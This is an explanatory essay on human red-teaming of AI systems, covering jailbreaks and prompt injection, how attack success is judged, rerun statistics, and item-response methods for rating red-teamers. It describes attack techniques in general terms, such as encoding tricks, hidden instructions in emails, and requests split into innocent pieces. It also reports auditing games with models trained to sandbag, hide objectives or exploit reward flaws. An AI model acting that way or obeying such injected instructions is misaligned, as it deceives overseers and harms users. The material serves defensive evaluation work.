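# What makes human red-teamers of AI systems effective, and whether it can be taught

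## What a human red-teamer does

A red-teamer attacks or probes an AI system to find out how it fails, so that its makers can repair the failure or at least warn people about it. The target is the model or product, together with its filters and tools, and a failure is any behaviour of the target that its makers or users would not accept. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Developers often take part, and the tests often run under controlled conditions. A 2023 US executive order used the same words and listed possible flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the list, which includes harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and risks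 of misuse.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency set up "red teams" to test the security of classified systems.

The meaning of "red-teaming" loosened when the term was applied to AI. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found it unclear what AI red-teaming was or how it related to the older practice in cybersecurity. They warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater". Later that year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) reported from the hacker convention DEF CON that most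 people now used the term to mean typing prompts into a language model and examining its responses. Visitors with a background in cybersecurity still took it to mean breaking into networks. Industry uses both senses. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red-teaming from content red-teaming. Security red-teaming tests whether an attacker can steal data from a system, corrupt it or shut it down. Content red-teaming looks for outputs that break a stated or implied promise about how the model behaves.

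### Attacks and accidents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. The attacker is the user. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests with little change, and companies pay well to learn of one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five questions in a biosafety set, from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation.

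In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. An AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a mail account) reads outside material in which the attacker has hidden instructions to divert it from the user's task. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Microsoft, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant gives the user a summary that contains a malicious link.

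Many failures need no attacker. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, point to two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs that cited cases a chatbot had made up. To look for such failures, a red-teamer acts as an ordinary user. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. In another operation, the team posed as a person in distress while talking to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user comes across it innocently than when an attacker extracts it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the contractor Scale AI, also count it as a failure when a model refuses a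 legitimate request for help with security.

### A session in five steps

One well-documented session took place at DEF CON in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a filter named WildGuard in front of it. The organisers asked them to find behaviour that contradicted the model card, the document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. Over two days 495 people produced 200 reports, according to McGregor and colleagues, some of whom sat on the judging panel. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission and wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

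A red-teamer first chooses a harm to look for. Shea-Blymyer read the model card for abilities that could hurt someone, remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research, and chose legal advice, which the card did not mention. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working in this order, from possible real-world harms back to the attacks that would cause them. CSET compares the choice to testing a bank vault. A bank would give its testers lockpicks if it feared burglars but personnel files if it feared smooth talkers, and testing for the wrong intruder would give it a false sense of security. At DEF CON, most reports described attacks on the filter, the obvious target. The judges returned more than half of all reports at the first review as too minor, most often because the report gave a single example of a weakness they already knew about.

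The red-teamer then guesses where the system is weak. Shea-Blymyer knew that language models readily invent facts, and guessed that OLMo would do so about the law. Guesses go wrong when the red-teamer misjudges what the target can do. For instance, larger models can often read text in unusual encodings, which an attacker can use to slip a request past the safeguards. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that trying this on a small model that cannot read the encoding wastes time. Red-teamers may also lack facts they need to guess well. The organisers had connected OLMo to its filter in an unusually permissive way that made jailbreaks easier. A harmful request led to a second prompt with an added instruction to refuse, rather than to a guaranteed refusal. Participants could not see this, and the judges discovered it only while working through the reports.

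The red-teamer then tries the attack, usually in many versions. Shea-Blymyer first tested whether the model would agree with common legal misconceptions. It often did, but checking each answer took close reading. The next idea was to ask for summaries of laws that did not exist, so that any summary would be false. NVIDIA's researchers, drawing on interviews with dozens of practitioners, describe a feel for the target that guides this stage. A red-teamer who senses that a refusal is near backs off or opens a fresh chat, but keeps pressing with small variations when the model seems about to give way. Someone without that feel will drop a line of attack too early or persist with one that won't work.

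A red-teamer has to be able to recognise a failure. Shea-Blymyer did not know at first that the designers wanted the guardrails to block all legal advice, and so did not realise that the earliest answers were failures whether or not they got the law right. Asking about invented laws made the other failures easy to recognise, but most subjects offer no such shortcut. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to call in specialists for answers on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons that neither they nor an AI judge could assess, and Ahmad and colleagues expect such assessments to require more knowledge as models improve. Red-teamers also often lack clear guidance. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, cite research on data workers who curate attack prompts and have to decide what is harmful without clear instructions. Even experienced judges disagree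 about what counts as success.

Last, the red-teamer reports the failure so that others can reproduce it. Ahmad and colleagues ask for the prompt, the output, the category of harm, the level of risk, and the reasoning behind that level. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with figures for how often each one worked. The judges replied that the report was promising but needed 20 prompts, and Shea-Blymyer won the prize after sending 12 more. The Allen Institute then changed the model card. Another participant, a security engineer, first submitted jailbreaks that had each worked once, and was frustrated when the judges would not accept them as proof of a flaw. After several conversations with the panel, the engineer learned to show that a failure was systematic, and earned $2,350. Programmes differ in how much repetition they require. NVIDIA's researchers treat one occurrence as proof that a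 failure is possible, while the public bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time.

A finding is a failure that a red-teamer has produced, recognised and reported. Someone who is very good at producing failures but poor at recognising or reporting them may therefore end a session with no findings.

### Who does the work

Organisations seldom leave all five steps to one person. The usual arrangements differ in who attacks and in how much the organiser decides beforehand.

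An in-house team works for the developer. Microsoft's team, which dates from 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. It identifies risks and leaves the product teams to fix them. Contracted attackers come from outside firms that specialise in breaking AI systems. The developer and the firm negotiate what counts as a violation, and Oathout and colleagues advise settling this before testing starts.

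Subject experts such as doctors, lawyers or biologists contribute knowledge of the harm, though they may never have attacked a model before. OpenAI put out an open call for such people when it set up its Red Teaming Network. Its testing had started internally but by then already included a group of outside experts. In July, Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that Microsoft had formed an alliance with universities, independent researchers and regional experts for similar reasons.

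A paid crowd is a large group of people, mostly without special training, who write attacks for a fee. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of earlier exercises, puts a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic in this category. The study involved between 100 and 999 people.

Open competitions, which run for a fixed period, and bug bounties, which are standing offers, invite outsiders to attack AI systems and pay for results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the host, the security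 company Gray Swan, relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. In all these arrangements, people may now work beside automated attackers, which are AI systems that write and refine attacks without a person directing each step.

### The comparison with software testing

Red-teaming an AI model is much like looking for faults in software, which people did long before chatbots existed. A penetration tester makes an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, and has to choose a way in, try it, notice that it worked and write it up. A software tester may follow cases written in advance (scripted testing) or design each test in light of the last result (exploratory testing), which is close to what Shea-Blymyer did with OLMo. Software testing is also easier to study by experiment, because a researcher can plant faults in a program, give it to a group of testers and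 count what each of them missed. Nobody has a full list of an AI model's failures, so researchers can see what red-teamers found but not what they overlooked.

Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, goes further and argues that AI red-teaming is part of software testing and should use that field's four decades of experience. The two are similar, but less so in some ways that matter for judging red-teamers.

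A model's output varies from run to run. If a prompt produces a failure in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a failure occurs in one run in twenty, a red-teamer who tries the prompt once will miss it 95% of the time, and one who tries it twenty times will still miss it about 36% of the time. Two equally able red-teamers can therefore get different results. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software is unpredictable too. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaw led to several deaths in 1986. The flaw was a race condition, an error in the order of operations that appears erratically and is hard to reproduce. They are right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that security vulnerabilities in traditional software are usually reproducible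 and explainable, whereas a red-teamer who gets a harmful answer from a model often knows neither how likely it is to recur nor why it appeared.

A tester can check an invoice program against the rules for invoices, but no specification lists every correct answer for a model that will discuss anything. Somebody must first say what the model is supposed to do, and McGregor and colleagues found that without a statement of intent there was no way to show a violation. The organisers at DEF CON had to write a new model card, with deliberately unachievable claims, to give participants something to contradict. Skill at finding faults against a written standard may not carry over fully to work where the standard is incomplete.

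Targets also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in September 2025 for GPT-5 alone. By April 2026 the target was GPT-5.5, and in July OpenAI (2026) announced that only GPT-5.6 would count after July 27. A tester who has spent ten years with one accounting program knows where it breaks, but no red-teamer can become that familiar with a model that is replaced within months. Some knowledge does carry over. In the contest that CAISI describes, attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the reverse. Studies of software testers are therefore a better guide to how people search, and the conditions they work under, than to the value of knowing one system well.

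## Deciding what counts as a finding

A red-teamer's score is a count of successful attacks, so it is only as reliable as the rule for judging success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks a model for fake news. The model writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases counts the attack as a success because the reply contains none, but a human judge may call it a failure because the headline is unlikely to harm anyone.

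### The choice of judge

Most published work includes little explanation of how it decides what counts as a finding. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

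To see how much this matters, the team had eight judges from the reviewed papers score the same 2,080 replies. It got the replies by sending 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024), with each of two attacks. The judges were a program that searches for refusals, three classifiers (models that sort text into safe and unsafe), and OpenAI's GPT-4o with four sets of grading instructions. The first author also labelled all 1,040 replies to the weaker attack by hand.

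By the author's labels, the weaker attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The eight judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, almost always that the attack had failed. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the author had found. The judges therefore disagreed about most of the replies that a red-teamer would want to report.

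The cutoff for success also affected the measured rate. One set of instructions had GPT-4o grade each reply from 1 to 5. The same grades gave a success rate of 4.6% if 3 or higher counted as success, and 1.3% if only a 5 did, which is the convention in some of the reviewed papers.

In one comparison, which model looked more robust depended on which automated judge scored the attack. The attack's success rate was 4.4% on Llama 2 and 1.9% on Llama 3 according to a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, but 3.5% on Llama 2 and 7.7% on Llama 3 according to OpenAI's moderation filter. Only the moderation filter's gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the author's own labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes the author counted on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The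 moderation filter, which receives the reply without the request, flagged 34 replies from Llama 3 that the author did not count. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons.

The difference was large enough that all eight judges ranked the second attack above the first, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore matters most when successes are rare or two targets have similar success rates, which is often the case with well-defended models.

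Some of the disagreement was error, but some came from different ideas of success, which can mean that the model did as it was told or that the result could hurt someone. Wan and colleagues used a rule that combined the two. For weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps counted even if the steps would not work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly do harm. Applying the rule also took knowledge, and the annotator could tell whether code would run but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Only one annotator made the hand labels, so they are a reference point and may contain errors.

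Automated judges also make many mistakes when the rule is settled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks and found them only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. But flagged replies are what a red-teamer submits. Using a panel of judges helped little, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack sent up to 10,000 variants of each request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

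A team can choose whether its judge errs towards accepting failed attacks or missing successful ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counted an attack as successful only if the reply passed three separate automated checks. Against 600 human labels, this judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. The industry consortium MLCommons tuned its judge the other way. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The first kind of judge suits a team about to announce that a product is broken, and the second suits a developer who will have people check every flag. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends publishing such error rates beside every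 success rate. The need is clear from its own test, in which three language models judging the same replies caught anywhere from 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity. They draw a parallel with medicine, where a new treatment can't be judged better just because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate.

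They set two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, concerns what each test is meant to measure. Both tests must use the same definition of success and the same range of harmful goals. Both must give the attacker the same access and number of tries, and combine those tries into a score in the same way. The second, measurement validity, concerns how well each test measures what it is meant to. The requests must actually be harmful, and the judge must apply the stated definition accurately to both targets.

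Their main example of a comparison that breaks the first condition comes from Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method. The new method got 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the rival method got one try. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, on a setting that made its replies more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though under a different judge. Llama 2 is out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any target whose replies vary, whether the attacker is a person or a program.

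The second condition fails if the requests are harmless, because a high success rate on them is then weak evidence about safety. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one request, among the set's ten about political activities, where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

It also fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different targets. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. On average,

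measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α).

Suppose that attacks succeed half the time on each of two targets, and that the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first target, the judge identifies 76% of successes correctly and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it identifies 90% of successes correctly and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second target looks much less safe, although attacks succeed equally often on both.

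The formula also shows why a team should check its judge on the replies it is scoring. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe replies and catches most unsafe ones should flag at least 37.9% of all replies. The rate reported for the MLCommons benchmark under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies there than among the 859 hand-labelled replies used to check it. Those 859 replies came from fewer requests and a different panel of models. Measuring the difference would require labels from the benchmark itself.

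None of this applies to a red-teamer who only wants to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work, since one surprising failure can be worth knowing about even without an estimate of how often it happens.

### One attack, thousands of prompts

A correct count of successful prompts can still mislead if most of them exploit the same weakness. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026), Zorz reported on an experiment by He, Wang and colleagues (*PIPETTE*, 2026) in which the larger of two collections of attacks made the worse training material.

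Researchers had two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, write prompt injections against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection to resist attacks, and tested both copies on 40 tasks from another source, using three attacks not used in the training. Under the most successful of these attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was compromised on 47.5% of the tasks (19), compared with 27.5% (11) for the other copy.

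The team repeated the test with a second model and a second method of retraining. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but in every setup except the first the gap was only one or two tasks out of 40. On the second model, the two collections were also almost the same size. The study is therefore good evidence that more successful attacks don't necessarily make a better defence, but weak evidence that they make a worse one. The attackers were also programs, and human red-teamers may repeat themselves less.

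He and colleagues think each program kept using a trick once it worked because every success earned a reward. Both programs also had a built-in incentive to vary their attacks, but it rewarded differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To count techniques instead of wordings, the researchers had a language model explain how each injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical procedure then reduced thousands of explanations to a short list of recurring techniques. An injection counted as new to the extent that the techniques already on the list could not explain it. The researchers also scored how well each list explained a set of attacks from elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the list from RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped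 improving early. The list from an attacker that earned extra reward for unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.6. A language model also produces these scores, so it needs the same checks as any other judge.

Human attackers also reuse attacks that work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant in the 2025 prompt-injection contest that CAISI also described had 63 nearly identical successes across 21 of the 41 scenarios. The researchers had removed only exact copies, and wrote that they did not know the right way to merge attempts that shared a strategy.

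Software testers have an easier version of this problem because a program that crashes leaves a record of which functions were running. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well AI models find bugs, treats two crashes as one if they share the type of fault and up to three function names. One defect can still count twice if a tester reaches it by two routes, and only a person reading the code can tell for certain. A language model leaves no such record, so the red-teamer has to form a theory of why an attack works and then test it, for example by rewriting the prompt completely while keeping the supposed trick. If the attack still works, the new prompt counts as the same finding as the old one. It helps to ask whether one repair would stop both. At DEF CON, the judges who asked Shea-Blymyer for 20 prompts treated them as evidence for a single flaw.

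### Severity

Two distinct failures may differ greatly in the harm they could do. Oathout and colleagues have graders score the request first, from the prompt alone, because a harmless reply makes a prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. The graders then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

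The two scores together give a level of severity. For example, if the model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is of medium severity if the user asked to check their own code, and critical if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation because an attacker can ask for a tool in three pieces that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, the user's request is innocent, so graders instead score the hidden instruction and then how the agent responded to it.

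Maple and colleagues grade replies in more detail, with two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In most categories a 2 on either score makes the reply a violation, so a model that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still fails. Nine people who rated 40 replies agreed more on the final verdict (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63). A report that gives a severity level should therefore also give the scores behind it, so that another grader can see where their judgments differ.

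Severity should also stay separate from how often the failure occurs. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts score each weakness from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. A single total would hide the difference between a severe but rare failure and a trivial one that happens every time.

### Reruns and transfer

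A prompt may work once by chance. Suppose a red-teamer sends 1,000 different prompts, each with a 2% chance of success. About 20 will work, but if the red-teamer runs those 20 again, probably none will. A prompt's success rate should therefore exclude the run in which the red-teamer discovered the failure and include every fresh run, whether or not it succeeds.

Ordinary software has this problem to a lesser degree. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes AI systems that found 248 distinct ways to crash the core of Windows. When the researchers replayed each attack four times, 186 caused a crash every time.

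Timm and colleagues retest jailbreaks on new requests as well as in new runs. They first try each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in a field such as chemistry, and keep it if it works on at least four. They then try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if it works on at least half. Finally, they test the remaining jailbreaks on the full set of 72 requests, and count as universal only those that work on at least 75%. The repeated screening makes a jailbreak much less likely to pass by luck. One with a true success rate of 30% would pass the first screen about one time in five, but the second only about one time in 30.

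An attack can also transfer to other models, as attacks on the more robust models did in the 2025 contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attack that transfers widely probably exploits something that many models share, so other developers need to know about it. An attack that works on only one product may be just as harmful to that product's users.

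### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a red-teamer tests an assistant that reads a company's email. The red-teamer submits 100 prompt injections that an automated judge has marked as successful. Under the rule the team wrote in advance, an attack succeeds if the assistant does something that the attacker wanted and the user would not accept.

A person checks the 100 transcripts against this rule and rejects 23. In most of these, the assistant had quoted the hidden instruction to warn the user, and the judge mistook the quotation for obedience. The other 77 exploit six weaknesses. The team scores the hidden instruction and the assistant's response separately, then combines the two scores into a severity level. It then picks a typical prompt for each weakness and runs it 20 times from a fresh start. If a prompt works at least ten times, the team also tries it on three other assistants.

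| Weakness | Prompts | Worst result | Successes in 20 reruns | Severity | Other assistants affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows style instructions found in emails | 38 | Adds a slogan to a summary | 19 | Low | 3 of 3 |
| Believes a false claim that the user has approved an action | 16 | Forwards a confidential message to an outsider | 14 | Critical | 2 of 3 |
| Obeys instructions in attachments | 11 | Leaves a payment deadline out of a summary | 12 | High | 0 of 3 |
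| Copies links without checking them | 6 | Gives the user a link to a scam | 17 | High | 1 of 3 |
| Confuses two customers' accounts | 4 | Reveals one customer's records to another | 1 | Critical | Not tried |
| Misreads text in mixed alphabets | 2 | Deletes a draft | 0 | Medium | Not tried |

Four weaknesses are repeatable, but one of them only lets an attacker add a slogan. The other three are serious and account for 33 of the original 100 prompts. The slogan weakness accounts for more prompts than any other, so counting prompts would have given the red-teamer the most credit for a trivial finding.

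The reruns give only rough estimates. Fourteen successes in 20 could come from a true rate anywhere between about 48% and 85%. The deleted draft never recurred, but a failure that happens in one run in ten would not appear in 20 reruns about 12% of the time. The leaked customer records appeared only once, but at that rate an assistant that handles thousands of emails a day would leak records often. The team therefore reruns that attack another 200 times before deciding whether to set it aside.

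## Estimating a red-teamer's skill

The red-teamer in the email example found three serious, repeatable weaknesses. Whether that was a good result depends on how many weaknesses the assistant had, how hard they were to find and how long the search took. A better red-teamer might have found only one in a more secure product.

### Why raw counts mislead

Dziemian and colleagues report that in the 2025 prompt-injection contest, 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, someone eight times as successful as the average attacker on Claude would succeed in 4% of attempts, less than half the average rate against Gemini.

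Participants could switch freely between AI models and scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that nobody could pick a model by reputation, but participants could still notice which targets were easier to attack and keep choosing them. Success rates also differed by setting. Attacks on agents that used tools such as email or shopping software succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for attacks on coding agents.

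A red-teamer's count of successful attacks also tends to rise with the number of attempts. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected almost 39,000 attacks on early Anthropic models from 324 crowd workers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and about 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fee for each set of five conversations, and some reused one template with different words filled in. Dividing successes by attempts corrects for volume, but not for reused templates or for workers choosing easy topics.

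Ganguli and colleagues dealt with the choice of target by assigning workers to AI models at random, without telling them which one they had. They then estimated a score for each worker's effectiveness relative to the average, with a 95% interval. The estimates adjusted for the AI model, how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the platform the worker came from. The method also pulls the scores of people with few attempts towards the average, so a newcomer doesn't rank at the top after two lucky attacks. The scores were based on an automated judge's rating of the worst reply in each conversation, so the judge's errors affect them.

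### Skill minus difficulty

Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Their usual tool is item-response theory, which estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person one skill, s, and each task one difficulty, d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s − d

Here p is the person's chance of success. The left side is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra point of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

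A red-teaming task consists of a target, a result to get from it, and a fixed limit on tries or time. To compare red-teamers' success rates, everyone must have the same limit.

Suppose that red-teamer A succeeds on 30% of tasks of difficulty 2. The log-odds are log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so A's skill is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15. Red-teamer B succeeds on 75% of tasks of difficulty −1. The log-odds are log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so B's skill is −1 + 1.10 = 0.10. A is the stronger, although B's success rate is two and a half times as high. The formula also gives the success rates to expect if the two attempted the same tasks:

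| Difficulty of task | A (skill 1.15) | B (skill 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0 | 76% | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% |

Being sure of such a gap takes many tasks. If A and B had attempted 20 tasks each, the 95% interval for the difference between their skills would run from about −0.3 to 2.4, so B might be the more skilled. With 100 tasks each, it would run from about 0.4 to 1.7. Both intervals treat the tasks' difficulties as known exactly, although in practice they never are.

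We learn the most about a red-teamer's skill from tasks they have an even chance of completing. If their chance is 5%, it takes about 105 tasks to learn as much as from 20 tasks at even odds. At 0.5%, the average success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, it takes about 1,000. A company that tests red-teamers only on its best-defended product will therefore mostly measure luck, unless it gives them a lot of time.

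More elaborate versions of the model add a number for how sharply each task separates skilled people from less skilled ones. In a cybersecurity example in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), attacks by state-backed hackers separated good security products from poor ones most sharply, and port scanning (checking a computer for open connections) least sharply. When tasks differ in this way, someone with more successes can receive a lower skill estimate than someone with fewer. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) reports several such cases among crowd workers who took a language test. By contrast, when everyone attempts the same tasks, the Rasch model ranks people exactly as a simple count of successes would, so it improves on a count only when people have attempted different tasks.

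### Shared tasks

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to estimate them along with the skills. The analyst starts with a guess at everyone's skill, works out which difficulties fit the results best, uses those to recalculate the skills, and keeps repeating the last two steps.

This works only if the red-teamers share tasks, directly or through other people. If A and B have no tasks in common, and nobody else has attempted both sets, the results fit equally well whether A is a strong red-teamer with hard tasks or a weak one with easy tasks. A third person, C, could distinguish the two by attempting both sets. If C succeeds on 12% of A's tasks and 73% of B's, the log-odds are about −2 and 1, so A's tasks are about 3 points harder on the log-odds scale.

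Relying on one person for the comparison is risky, though, because C might happen to be unusually good at the kind of task B was given. It is safer to have every red-teamer attempt the same core tasks, from easy to hard, before choosing others. Random assignment, as in the 2022 study, also helps because it keeps the best red-teamers from concentrating on particular targets.

Without one or the other, estimates of difficulty are rough. In the 2025 contest, the success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. If the people attacking each model were equally skilled, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.9 points harder. Equal skill is plausible because Dziemian and colleagues found that most of the 13 AI models drew between 130 and 160 attackers each, but the models didn't all face the same attackers, and the attackers didn't put in equal effort.

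The scale has no natural zero either, because adding one point to every skill and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. *MathDuels* (2026), a contest in which AI models set each other mathematics problems, fixes the rating of one reference model so that scores from different runs are comparable. A red-team programme could do the same with an open model and filter that it keeps unchanged from year to year, provided some of the tasks stay secret.

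Psychologists have used these methods to test people in other jobs. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) describes a test for people who judge whether two photographs show the same face. The paper warns about response bias. Someone who tends to answer "different" will do well on pairs of different faces and badly on matching pairs, whatever their skill. A red-teamer who reports everything suspicious has a similar bias, which a test containing only faulty targets would reward.

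### Planted failures

Organisers can count what a red-teamer missed if they use seeded failures, which they have planted themselves. In an auditing game, they train an AI model to have a hidden flaw and ask a team that doesn't know the flaw to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Because only four teams took part, the share of comparable teams that would succeed could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

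The game had no harmless models to serve as decoys, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their real ability on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell which were which. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones, so it judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, the team judged two correctly, which is fewer than the 2.5 it would have got right on average by tossing a coin for each model.

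If the game had contained only the two sandbagging models, the team's first result would have been a respectable one out of two. Decoys also help show how much less likely a model is to be unsafe when a red-teamer finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this from two rates, the share of unsafe models in which a procedure finds harm and the share of safe models in which it does. If the rates are 90% and 10%, as in one of Kaur's illustrations, finding nothing cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. A game with decoys gives both rates, whereas a red-teamer's record of successful attacks gives at most the first.

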